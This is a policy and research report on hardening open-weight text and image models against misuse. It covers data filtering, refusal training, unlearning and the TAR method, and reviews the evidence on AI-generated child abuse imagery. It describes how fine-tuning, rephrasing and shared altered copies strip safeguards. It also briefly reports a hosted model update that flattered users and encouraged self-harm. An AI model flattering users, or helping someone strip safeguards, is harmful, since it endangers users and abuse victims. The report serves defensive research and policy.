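# Protecting open-weight models and synthetic media generators against deliberate misuse: regulation, standards and funding

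## How safeguards work, how they are bypassed, and what policy can aim for

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them, which determine what it produces from a given input. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs the model on a very large collection of text, images, video or audio, measures how far its output is from the examples, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times. The model's abilities come from the data and are stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

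Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It costs far less than the original training, and a hospital or translation firm might use it to adapt a general model to its own work. Developers also use it to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but other people can use it to undo that training, which is much of the reason openly released models are hard to protect.

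Developers offer models in two main ways. Users reach a hosted model through its developer's website or programming interface, so the developer keeps the weights and sees the requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, typically from a model hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Both kinds include synthetic media generators, the models and services that make or alter images, video or audio.

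*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, lists several benefits of open release: outside researchers can inspect a model, users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model when its developer never would. But nobody can take a release back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because it could stop offering the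 file but could not remove the copies people already have.

### Three places for a safeguard

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure meant to stop people using a model for harm. Hardening means making safeguards more difficult to remove or evade. Developers can put safeguards in the training data, in the weights, or in the service around the model.

In data filtering, a developer removes hazardous or abusive material before training so that the model never learns from it. After training, the developer can change the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, or by trying to make it lose specified knowledge, which is called unlearning, or concept erasure for image generators. The operator of a hosted model can also add safeguards to the service, which is everything it runs around the weights. Filters check requests and outputs, account checks establish who is making the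 requests, and monitoring detects patterns of abuse that no single request would reveal. A service can also add content marking, a signal in or attached to generated media that shows its origin, such as a watermark or a signed record.

Someone who downloads a model gets only the safeguards the developer built into its training data and weights, not those of the hosted service. If the developer releases filters alongside the weights, the user can leave them off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. They still think such filters are well worth releasing, and a company that runs the model honestly has good reason to keep them on. Content marking can also be bypassed. Tse and colleagues point out that a person running a generator at home can skip the marking step and can remove marks the developer has built into the weights.

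Safeguards in a model's weights are copied with the file, but they are open to tampering, which means changing the model's weights or inner workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues write that a person can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. It is therefore useful to measure a safeguard's tamper resistance, which is how much tampering it survives, counted in training steps, data, money or time. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards without the user intending or noticing it.

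Data filtering holds up best after a model is downloaded, because the model contains no suppressed ability for a user to restore. But a determined person can train the missing knowledge into the model, and a model that lacks dangerous information can still use it when someone supplies it during use, for example through a search tool.

A hosted model is easier to protect than an open-weight model, mainly because it can have safeguards in all three places at once. But some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards that way too.

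### Four routes to misuse

Someone intent on misuse can use prompts to get past a hosted model's safeguards, alter an open-weight model, download a copy that someone else has altered, or use a tool deliberately built without safeguards. A responsible developer has a lot of influence over the first route and almost none over the last.

**Persuading a hosted model** means finding a request that gets past both the model's training and the filters around it. People do succeed. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, it emerged in September 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, had been used in ways that could support biological weapons work. But the developer of a hosted model can correct a weakness for every user at once, close accounts and keep records. The records seem to matter at least as much as the model's refusals.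 The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that assesses online child abuse imagery and works to get it removed, follows offenders' discussions on the dark web. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes communities that advise members against hosted services, and forums that ban people who try them, for fear that the operator could trace the activity to a person. This is good evidence that logging deters offenders careful enough to join such forums, but it may not deter others, such as a teenager who fakes a picture of a classmate without thinking about logs.

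**Altering an open-weight model** takes some skill and hardware, and how much depends heavily on the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and change no weights; skilled developers working on a single machine; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. Seriously altering the largest text models takes so much computing power that it is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. By contrast, the IWF describes a shift in who adapts image generators, from technical specialists to ordinary users. Until the day of release, the developer can influence what goes into the training data, how hard the safeguards are to strip, and whether the weights are published at all, but that influence ends once the model is released.

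**Downloading an altered copy** needs no such skill. Once one person has tampered with a model and shared it, everyone else can simply download the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In December 2025, IWF analysts examined one dark web forum and found 202 models for making abuse imagery on offer, some of them built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who adapt off-the-shelf models and sell them at significant profit. Developers can affect this only indirectly, by making the first alteration harder. The hubs that host altered models can control those copies more directly.

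**Using a tool whose maker wants no safeguards** bypasses responsible developers altogether. The best-known examples are nudification tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into nude or sexual ones. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, these tools can now also produce sexual videos of anyone whose picture is publicly available. It also describes companion sites that offer explicit conversation with simulated child characters, which members of the public reached by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social media. Responsible developers can do nothing about such tools unless they were built on those developers' open weights. Pressure on the tools' makers has to come from lawmakers and from the platforms that carry the advertisements.

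### The harms in proportion

The best-documented harm is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that includes material made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* announced that analysts had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* reports that the count rose 40%, from 4,512 to 6,310, and that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. These counts cover only still images, so the half-year figure is not comparable with the foundation's 2025 total of 8,029, which includes videos. AI-generated videos increased most abruptly, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into Category A, the most severe class in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without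 AI.

Realistic AI-generated imagery is still a small part of the abuse material that the IWF handles. In 2025 the IWF logged 491 reports containing such imagery, up from 193 in 2024. These made up less than 0.2% of the 311,610 reports of all kinds that it confirmed in 2025. The counts depend on where analysts look and what the public sends in, so part of a rise may reflect changes in searching. But people who run models on their own machines and share the results over encrypted networks leave little to count, and the IWF considers its figures an underestimate.

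Synthetic abuse material can involve real children. Offenders use AI to produce new images of known victims, years after the original abuse, and to turn innocent photographs, such as one from a school football page, into abuse material, as the child-safety organisation Thorn told Fortune (2026). Report Remove, a UK service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected faked imagery in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Of the reports the service had acted on by the end of June, 268 involved confirmed CSAM with suspected faking, according to ESCB. Some of these fakes may not have been made with AI, since the category covers any digital manipulation.

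Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common means of making synthetic CSAM, and the Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice". Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), date the step-change to the open image generators of 2021 and 2022. A Thorn case study for Partnership on AI (2024) found that the most popular tools in dark web communities were further-trained versions of a single early model, whose own training data had included abuse images. The sources agree that open models are the most common tools, but none gives the percentage of material made with them, which makes it harder to predict what hardening a given model would achieve.

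Non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without consent, overlaps with CSAM when the person is a child. Offenders are often young and have no specialist skills. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification tools, and investigators identified 11 boys as having made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people in the military and at more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

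People also use the same generators for impersonation and fraud, copying a face or voice to persuade somebody to send money, hand over a password or believe a false report. Tse and colleagues stress that a person running an open-weight generator without content marking can produce such fakes in bulk, which makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to tell them from genuine material.

Help with biological or cyber attacks is the gravest of these harms and has the least evidence of actual cases. Most of what is known comes from tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined the company's own gpt-oss models and judged the additional biological and cyber risk from releasing them to be small. They called their estimate noisy because most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the key steps of an attack. The risk also changes with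 each generation of models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months, while the developers of leading hosted models report that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds.

### What counts as success

Prevention is the most ambitious aim and the one officials tend to have in mind. A hosted service can come close to preventing particular uses. For an open-weight model, prevention is realistic only where the model lacks an ability and the attacker cannot add it, because someone with the weights and unlimited time will get past any other safeguard.

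Delay is a more modest aim and often a worthwhile one. If open-weight models trail closed models by 6 to 12 months, then offering a dangerous ability only through a hosted service delays its spread by roughly that long, and perhaps longer if open-weight developers filter their training data. The delay is useful if others spend it reducing the risk, for example by repairing vulnerable software or getting DNA suppliers to check the sequences that customers order. Otherwise the same harm happens later.

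A programme can also try to make misuse more expensive, more difficult or more likely to lead to arrest. Fewer people will then attempt it, though the most determined still will. A related aim is to reduce the number of casual offenders, who act because a tool is at hand and would not go looking for another. Thorn has documented young people who generated abusive images of classmates without fully grasping how serious this was. A refusal, or a search that turns up nothing usable, may be enough to stop them.

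The right aim depends on the harm. Each abusive image that is never made spares someone harm, so even a partial reduction in CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery is worth funding. A single successful biological attack could be catastrophic, and the people capable of one are unlikely to be dabblers, so a programme that deters dabblers but misses one serious group has achieved very little.

### Marginal risk

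Any of these aims has to reckon with the tools that people already have. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around the idea, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An assessor

1. specifies the threat: who would do what, and with which model;
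2. establishes the risk that exists without open models;
3. establishes the defences that exist already;
4. gathers evidence of what releasing the weights would add;
5. judges how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. sets out the uncertainties and assumptions.

Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argued that much of the disagreement arose because studies had examined different steps under different assumptions.

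The framework does make the argument more rigorous. The first open image generators added a great deal to what face-swapping tools could do. Another generator of the same quality, released today, would add much less, because offenders have copies of the old ones. But when developers apply this reasoning to release after release, each can report a small increase over the previous model, and the small increases add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five successive releases raises a risk by 10% over the one before. Each would pass a marginal-risk test that allows increases of up to 10%, but the risk would end up 61% higher than at the start. The OpenAI researchers saw this problem in their own method and recommended weighing absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

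### Estimating the net reduction

Existing tools limit the benefit of hardening just as they limit the marginal risk of a release. If a safeguard drives a person from one model to another, the harm has moved and the total is unchanged. A simple formula keeps track of this:

R = u × d × (1 − s)

R is the proportional reduction in total misuse, u is the share of misuse that ran through the model before hardening, d is the share of people misusing the model whom hardening deters from using it, and s is the share of those deterred who switch to another tool. The formula assumes that every user is responsible for the same amount of misuse.

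If u = 0.4, d = 0.7 and s = 0.6, then 400 of every 1,000 acts of misuse use the model. Hardening stops 280 of these, but 168 of the 280 happen anyway with another tool. The safeguard therefore deters 70% of the people who encounter it but prevents only 112 acts, about 11% of the total. These values, like all those in the table, are illustrative.

| Case | u | d | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 11% |
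| Stronger safeguard, same alternatives | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Same safeguard, fewer alternatives | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 20% |
| Someone publishes an altered copy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2% |
| A second developer of equal share hardens too | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 39% |

In this example, a large technical improvement, from 70% deterred to 90%, gains about three percentage points, while halving the share who switch gains more than eight. The result with two developers is more than three times that of the starting case, because joint action raises u and leaves people fewer alternatives. A developer who says that hardening one model alone will change little may well be right, but this is a better argument for common rules than for doing nothing.

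All three quantities are hard to estimate. For a new model, u may be low even where open-weight models dominate, because much of the misuse runs on older files that new safeguards cannot affect. A tampering evaluation, which tests what a model can do after testers have attacked its safeguards, gives some idea of d, but it measures the effort an attack takes, not how many people would make that effort. The quantity s is the hardest to observe because it requires knowing where people went next. Monitoring offenders' forums, as the IWF does, probably comes closest, but it misses casual offenders who never visit a forum.

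The formula also counts everyone who switches as a complete failure. Someone who falls back on a cruder generator, or loses a month finding a replacement, still counts fully toward s, so R understates the benefit wherever the alternatives are worse than the hardened model.

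## Filtering hazardous and abusive material out of training data

A training dataset may hold hundreds of millions of documents or billions of images, so people can check only a small sample and software has to filter the rest.

### How a filter works

The developer first defines the hazard in enough detail that two people would usually label a document the same way. "Biological weapons" is too vague, because a paper on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine team as well as an attacker. Experts then label a sample of documents as hazardous or harmless. The developer uses part of this sample to build the filter and the rest to test it.

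A first pass that takes little computation covers the whole collection. For text, software searches for technical terms that rarely appear outside the hazardous subject and keeps documents without them. For images, it can compare each file with a list of known abuse images or search the captions. A classifier, a small model trained on the labelled sample, then scores whatever the first pass flagged. The developer sets a threshold and removes anything that scores above it.

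The developer removes those documents, trains the model, and then tests whether it lacks the hazardous knowledge and whether its ordinary abilities have suffered. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

Because hazardous documents are rare, even an accurate filter throws away far more harmless than hazardous material. Suppose a collection has 400 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 400,000, are hazardous. A filter that catches 98% of the hazardous documents misses 8,000. If it also wrongly removes 2% of the harmless documents, or about 8 million, fewer than one in 20 of the documents it removes are hazardous.

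A second filtering stage can restore many of the harmless documents that the first filter flagged, but it also lets some hazardous ones back in. For example, a classifier that rechecks every flagged document might restore 90% of the harmless ones and 2% of the hazardous ones.

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents left in | 8,000 | 15,840 |
| Harmless documents removed | 7,992,000 | 799,200 |
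| Hazardous share of what is removed | 5% | 32% |

The second stage spares more than 7 million harmless documents from removal but nearly doubles the amount of hazardous material left in the data. For abuse images, a developer should accept the results in the first column without much hesitation. The choice is harder for biology because the harmless documents lost are disproportionately the ones that doctors and students need.

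### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering in a text model. Researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in whether and how they had filtered the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words). The filters targeted published research on subjects close to biological threats, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology.

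The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. In the stricter version of the filter, the team removed the rest, roughly 35 million of 410 million documents. In the other versions, a classifier reviewed some or all of the flagged documents. To be cautious, the team set the classifier to remove any document if the estimated probability of a hazard reached just over 1%. Even the version that used the most computing added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

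On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, and between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The share of removals that are wrongful must be much higher in an ordinary web collection, because very few documents there are hazardous, compared with more than a third of the test documents.

The filtered models knew less about the target subject. On multiple-choice questions chosen so that a model could not easily guess from the wording of the answers, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 37%, where blind guessing gives 25%. On a harder version, in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing. The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on four general tests, with an average of 56.1% without filtering,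 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.9% with a version that used the classifier in the last stage of training.

The team then fine-tuned the models on text about the target subject to see how quickly the knowledge returned. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. Defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold. Harmless further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, an alternative defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a hazardous subject.

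The 10,000 steps alone offer limited protection. The team concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training material to be harder, and note that the stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing for one such attack costs about $50 if a suitable dataset is already available. Most of the protection therefore comes from the difficulty of getting hazardous data, and it disappears if somebody publishes a good collection.

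The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use the removed information if someone supplies it in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the team gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences was stronger than one with either alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This limit matters less when the person could find the passage with a search engine, because the model then adds only help in understanding it. On a hosted model, the ability to use supplied text can be useful, because an operator could give vetted biologists a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

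### Why filtering did little in gpt-oss

OpenAI reported a much less encouraging result for gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company reused filters from an earlier model and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It then trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing requests and compared them. o4-mini is a hosted model with similar general scores, and its data had not been cut in the same way. Effective filtering should have made gpt-oss weaker than o4-mini in biology, but it did no worse.

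The difference in method probably explains much of the difference in results. Halving a dataset still leaves a fact that appeared in 500 documents in about 250, which may be enough for a model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject. They also compared models of identical design, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways besides their biology data. Some of OpenAI's tests also asked for practical skills, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where strong general reasoning may make up for missing facts. The gpt-oss result is therefore good evidence that light filtering achieves little, but almost no evidence about the effect of thorough filtering.

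How well filtering works also depends on the subject removed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing an entire field of science can give durable protection, while removing a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxic language does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise technical facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a bad request. When they tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Hacking is a difficult intermediate case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

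### Tests in 2026

Later work supports the claim that filtering removes knowledge but casts doubt on how long the protection lasts. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein models, which predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They used five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones on other proteins but only about a third as much on viral ones, so filtering became more effective with size. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), saw the same trend in language models. They filtered individual tokens because removing whole documents discards too much useful text.

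However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the capability that Maiwald and colleagues had removed. The computing cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model. Filtering had also reduced capability mainly for one family of viruses, and it made almost no difference for some others.

*DETER* (2026), which filtered medical knowledge out of language models of up to about 1 billion parameters, reports an even faster recovery. Training the largest model on about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, undid the filtering. When the model was also trained to resist learning medicine, this took about 2 million tokens, which is still a small amount. These figures are not directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the subjects, models and definitions of recovery differ.

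The most direct challenge comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the measured advantage of filtering could vanish or reverse under a different form of attack. These attacks ran for 293 steps, so they did not repeat the original, longer test. But they show that the number of steps a model withstands applies only to the attack and model tested, so a regulator should not accept it as a guarantee.

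### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

Image generators show the effects of filtering training data late. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to more than 5 billion captioned images on the web. Developers used it to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the open-weight generator on which many later tools are based. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's builders removed illegal material using keywords and lists of known abuse images, and scored every remaining image for how likely it was to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

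Those measures did not keep out all CSAM. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected CSAM entries in LAION-5B, of which child-protection specialists confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from organisations including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The reissue did not change the models people had already trained on the original and downloaded.

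Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, to exclude images with a high score for sexual content. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the company relaxed it two weeks later in version 2.1. Researchers still obtained sexually explicit images from the 2.x models. Creţu and colleagues note that offenders favour the 1.x models, so releasing a filtered version did not end the use of earlier ones.

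### Removing nudity or removing children

Deleting every abuse image from a dataset is necessary but not sufficient, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on images of children and on sexual content may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. To prevent this, a developer has to remove either the images of children or the sexual content from the training data.

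Removing sexual content addresses more than one harm, since it also makes the model less useful for creating non-consensual imagery of adults. But it is hard to separate sexual content from art, medical images and swimwear, and the model loses some lawful uses. Removing depictions of children is a clearer rule, and Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human have recommended it for datasets that contain adult sexual material. However, it does not protect adults, and being unable to draw a family or a classroom is a serious loss for a general-purpose generator. One team removed all people from a training set and then could not get its model to produce a person of any kind.

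Creţu and colleagues tested filtering images of children out of training data and found that it worked poorly. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94% of the images of children in a test set, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children. In a collection of billions, the missed 6% would come to millions of images. For legal and ethical reasons the team could not test on abuse material, so they measured whether filtered models could still generate images of a child wearing glasses. The models did so within a dozen attempts, although the children looked about seven years older than those from unfiltered models. Brief fine-tuning removed almost all of the remaining difficulty. Filtering also had no measurable effect on whether someone could adapt a model to depict a particular child.

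The team concluded that this kind of filtering offers limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. Better detection would help hosted models more than open-weight ones. To imitate a perfect filter, the team chose a cartoon character created after a generator was trained. No prompt could make the generator produce the character until it had been fine-tuned a little. Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model struggled to draw playgrounds, and both filtered models drew mothers as older women. These experiments used small models and a mild substitute for the real harm, so the exact numbers may not carry over to commercial generators.

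Removing sexual content seems to work better, at least before anyone alters the model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, which included violence and hate as well as nudity. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them designed to draw out unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs fell from 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe to 16.6% when none were. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most, hardly affected hate and self-harm, and did not measurably reduce image quality. Ordinary prompts produced about 1% unsafe images whatever the training data, so filtering made a difference only when people were trying to get unsafe images.

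The remaining 16.6% again suggests that the model assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts. A stricter filter, which rejected any image that at least one of four classifiers flagged, lowered the figure only to 13.6%. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless pictures raised it from 16.6% to 25.3%, although the model trained on the cleanest data remained the safest. Friedrich and colleagues did not test illegal imagery, and neither they nor Creţu and colleagues trained a video generator, so it is unknown how far the findings apply to video.

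### What policy can do

Sharing filters is the cheapest measure. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the documents it had removed, because a ready-made collection of hazardous text would help attackers. For abuse images, the shared tool is a list of hashes, which are short codes that software computes from files. Developers can use the list to find copies of known abuse images without holding or looking at the originals. This reliably removes known images, but it cannot recognise new ones or solve the problem of combined concepts.

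Access to these lists is partly a legal question. Child-protection organisations have good reason to restrict them, because an open list would let offenders check which images investigators already know. But small non-profits and university groups build large datasets too, as do big companies. Lawmakers can authorise the organisations to supply the lists to any vetted builder, and can protect builders who find a match, report it and delete it. The cleaning of LAION-5B shows that this arrangement can work, though it would have been much more valuable to clean the dataset before its first release.

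Disclosure is currently the weakest point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks training data curation among the two most important techniques for such models, but says that developers' methods and their effectiveness are not publicly known. Disclosure has improved little since. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, covers the subject in one short passage, which names sexual content and personal data among the categories removed, gives no amounts or error rates, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

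A useful disclosure rule would require developers to report how they defined the hazard, what share of the data they removed, how many hazardous and harmless documents the filter misclassified in a labelled sample, and how the model performed before and after fine-tuning. With this information, an outsider could have seen at once that gpt-oss and *Deep Ignorance* had tested very different things. Developers could report all of it without publishing the removed material.

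Public money can pay for clean datasets that many developers can use, which single developers have little reason to provide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments with training data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. The computing contract for the *Deep Ignorance* training runs cost $476,000. For one collection of 34 million images, Creţu and colleagues estimated that the most accurate detector would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days if it checked the images one after another, so they used a weaker one. Sharing a dataset spreads such costs, and a funder could extend it to languages other than English, which both of these projects left out. Friedrich and colleagues found that removing a given proportion of unsafe images worked as well with 1 million images as with 8 million, but failed with 100,000, so funders can start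 with a moderately sized pilot to see whether a filter is worth applying to a much larger collection.

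## Training models to resist modification

Once a model has been trained, it is too late to filter its training data, but the developer can still change its weights, usually through refusal training. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or scores its answers and rewards it for declining. The model learns to recognise and decline certain kinds of request, but the training does not remove the knowledge needed to answer them. For example, a model trained not to explain how to make a toxin retains the relevant chemistry, much of which it also needs to help a pharmacology student.

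Refusals are easy to undo because the model already contains the relevant knowledge, so an attacker only has to change its habit of refusing. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Refusals are still worth having against casual offenders, and they last longer on a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune.

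### Unlearning

Unlearning targets the hazardous knowledge itself. The developer collects text on the hazardous subject and a larger amount of ordinary text, then trains the model to do badly on the hazardous text while maintaining its performance on the ordinary text. Some methods increase the model's errors on the hazardous text. Others, such as RMU and the circuit breaking tested in *Deep Ignorance*, disrupt how the model processes that text internally.

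A model that has unlearned a subject can score little better than guessing on questions about it, but the score does not show whether the knowledge is gone or just inaccessible. The speed of relearning is a better guide. If a model recovers a subject in 30 training steps, most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this speed on a model with 8 billion parameters. The unlearning method RMU failed after 23 to 40 steps in four of their five versions of the attack. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites work in which rephrasing the question was enough to bring back suppressed knowledge.

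### TAR, an early attempt at tamper resistance

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method intended to make unlearning last by simulating tampering attacks during training. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities developed it. TAR is now mainly of historical interest, but later teams still compare their methods with it, and it shows clearly how this family of defences works.

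TAR starts from a model that has already been through unlearning. In each round of training, software makes a copy of the model and attacks it with 64 steps of fine-tuning on data such as hazardous text. It then measures how well the attacked copy handles the hazardous subject and adjusts the original so that the next copy will do worse. The same adjustment also protects the original's ordinary abilities. The team ran 750 rounds, looking for weights that solve

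minimise over θ: λ₁ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that is low when the attacked model remains bad at the hazardous subject, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. L_retain is a penalty that is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and processes it internally much as it did before. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. For biology the team used 4 and 1, so tamper resistance counted more than ordinary ability.

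The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back. Rewarding the model for spreading its predictions evenly across possible next words eventually blocked the simulated attack over its whole length.

The team tested the result with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The average scores on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, were as follows.

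| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU (unlearning only) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The attacks reversed nearly all of RMU's effect and little of TAR's. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points, and its scores across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by an average of 10.6 points. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

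### What independent testers found

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, using the models that the developers had released. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues reran that evaluation with the same code, settings and data, and found that changing only the order of the training examples could make the defence fail. TAR was fragile in the same way. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the final version claims resistance to hundreds.

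Whether TAR withstands hundreds of steps depends on the attack. Rosati and colleagues found that it held for the full 510 steps of their test in one version of the attack but gave way after 66 to 126 steps in the other four. That is still two to three times as long as RMU lasted, so rehearsing attacks during training did add some resistance.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers across the field often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but the best result that outside testers have confirmed is only several hundred training steps. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because developers tune a defence until it beats the attacks they have thought of, whereas an outside tester, like a real attacker, starts from the finished defence and looks for attacks it does not cover.

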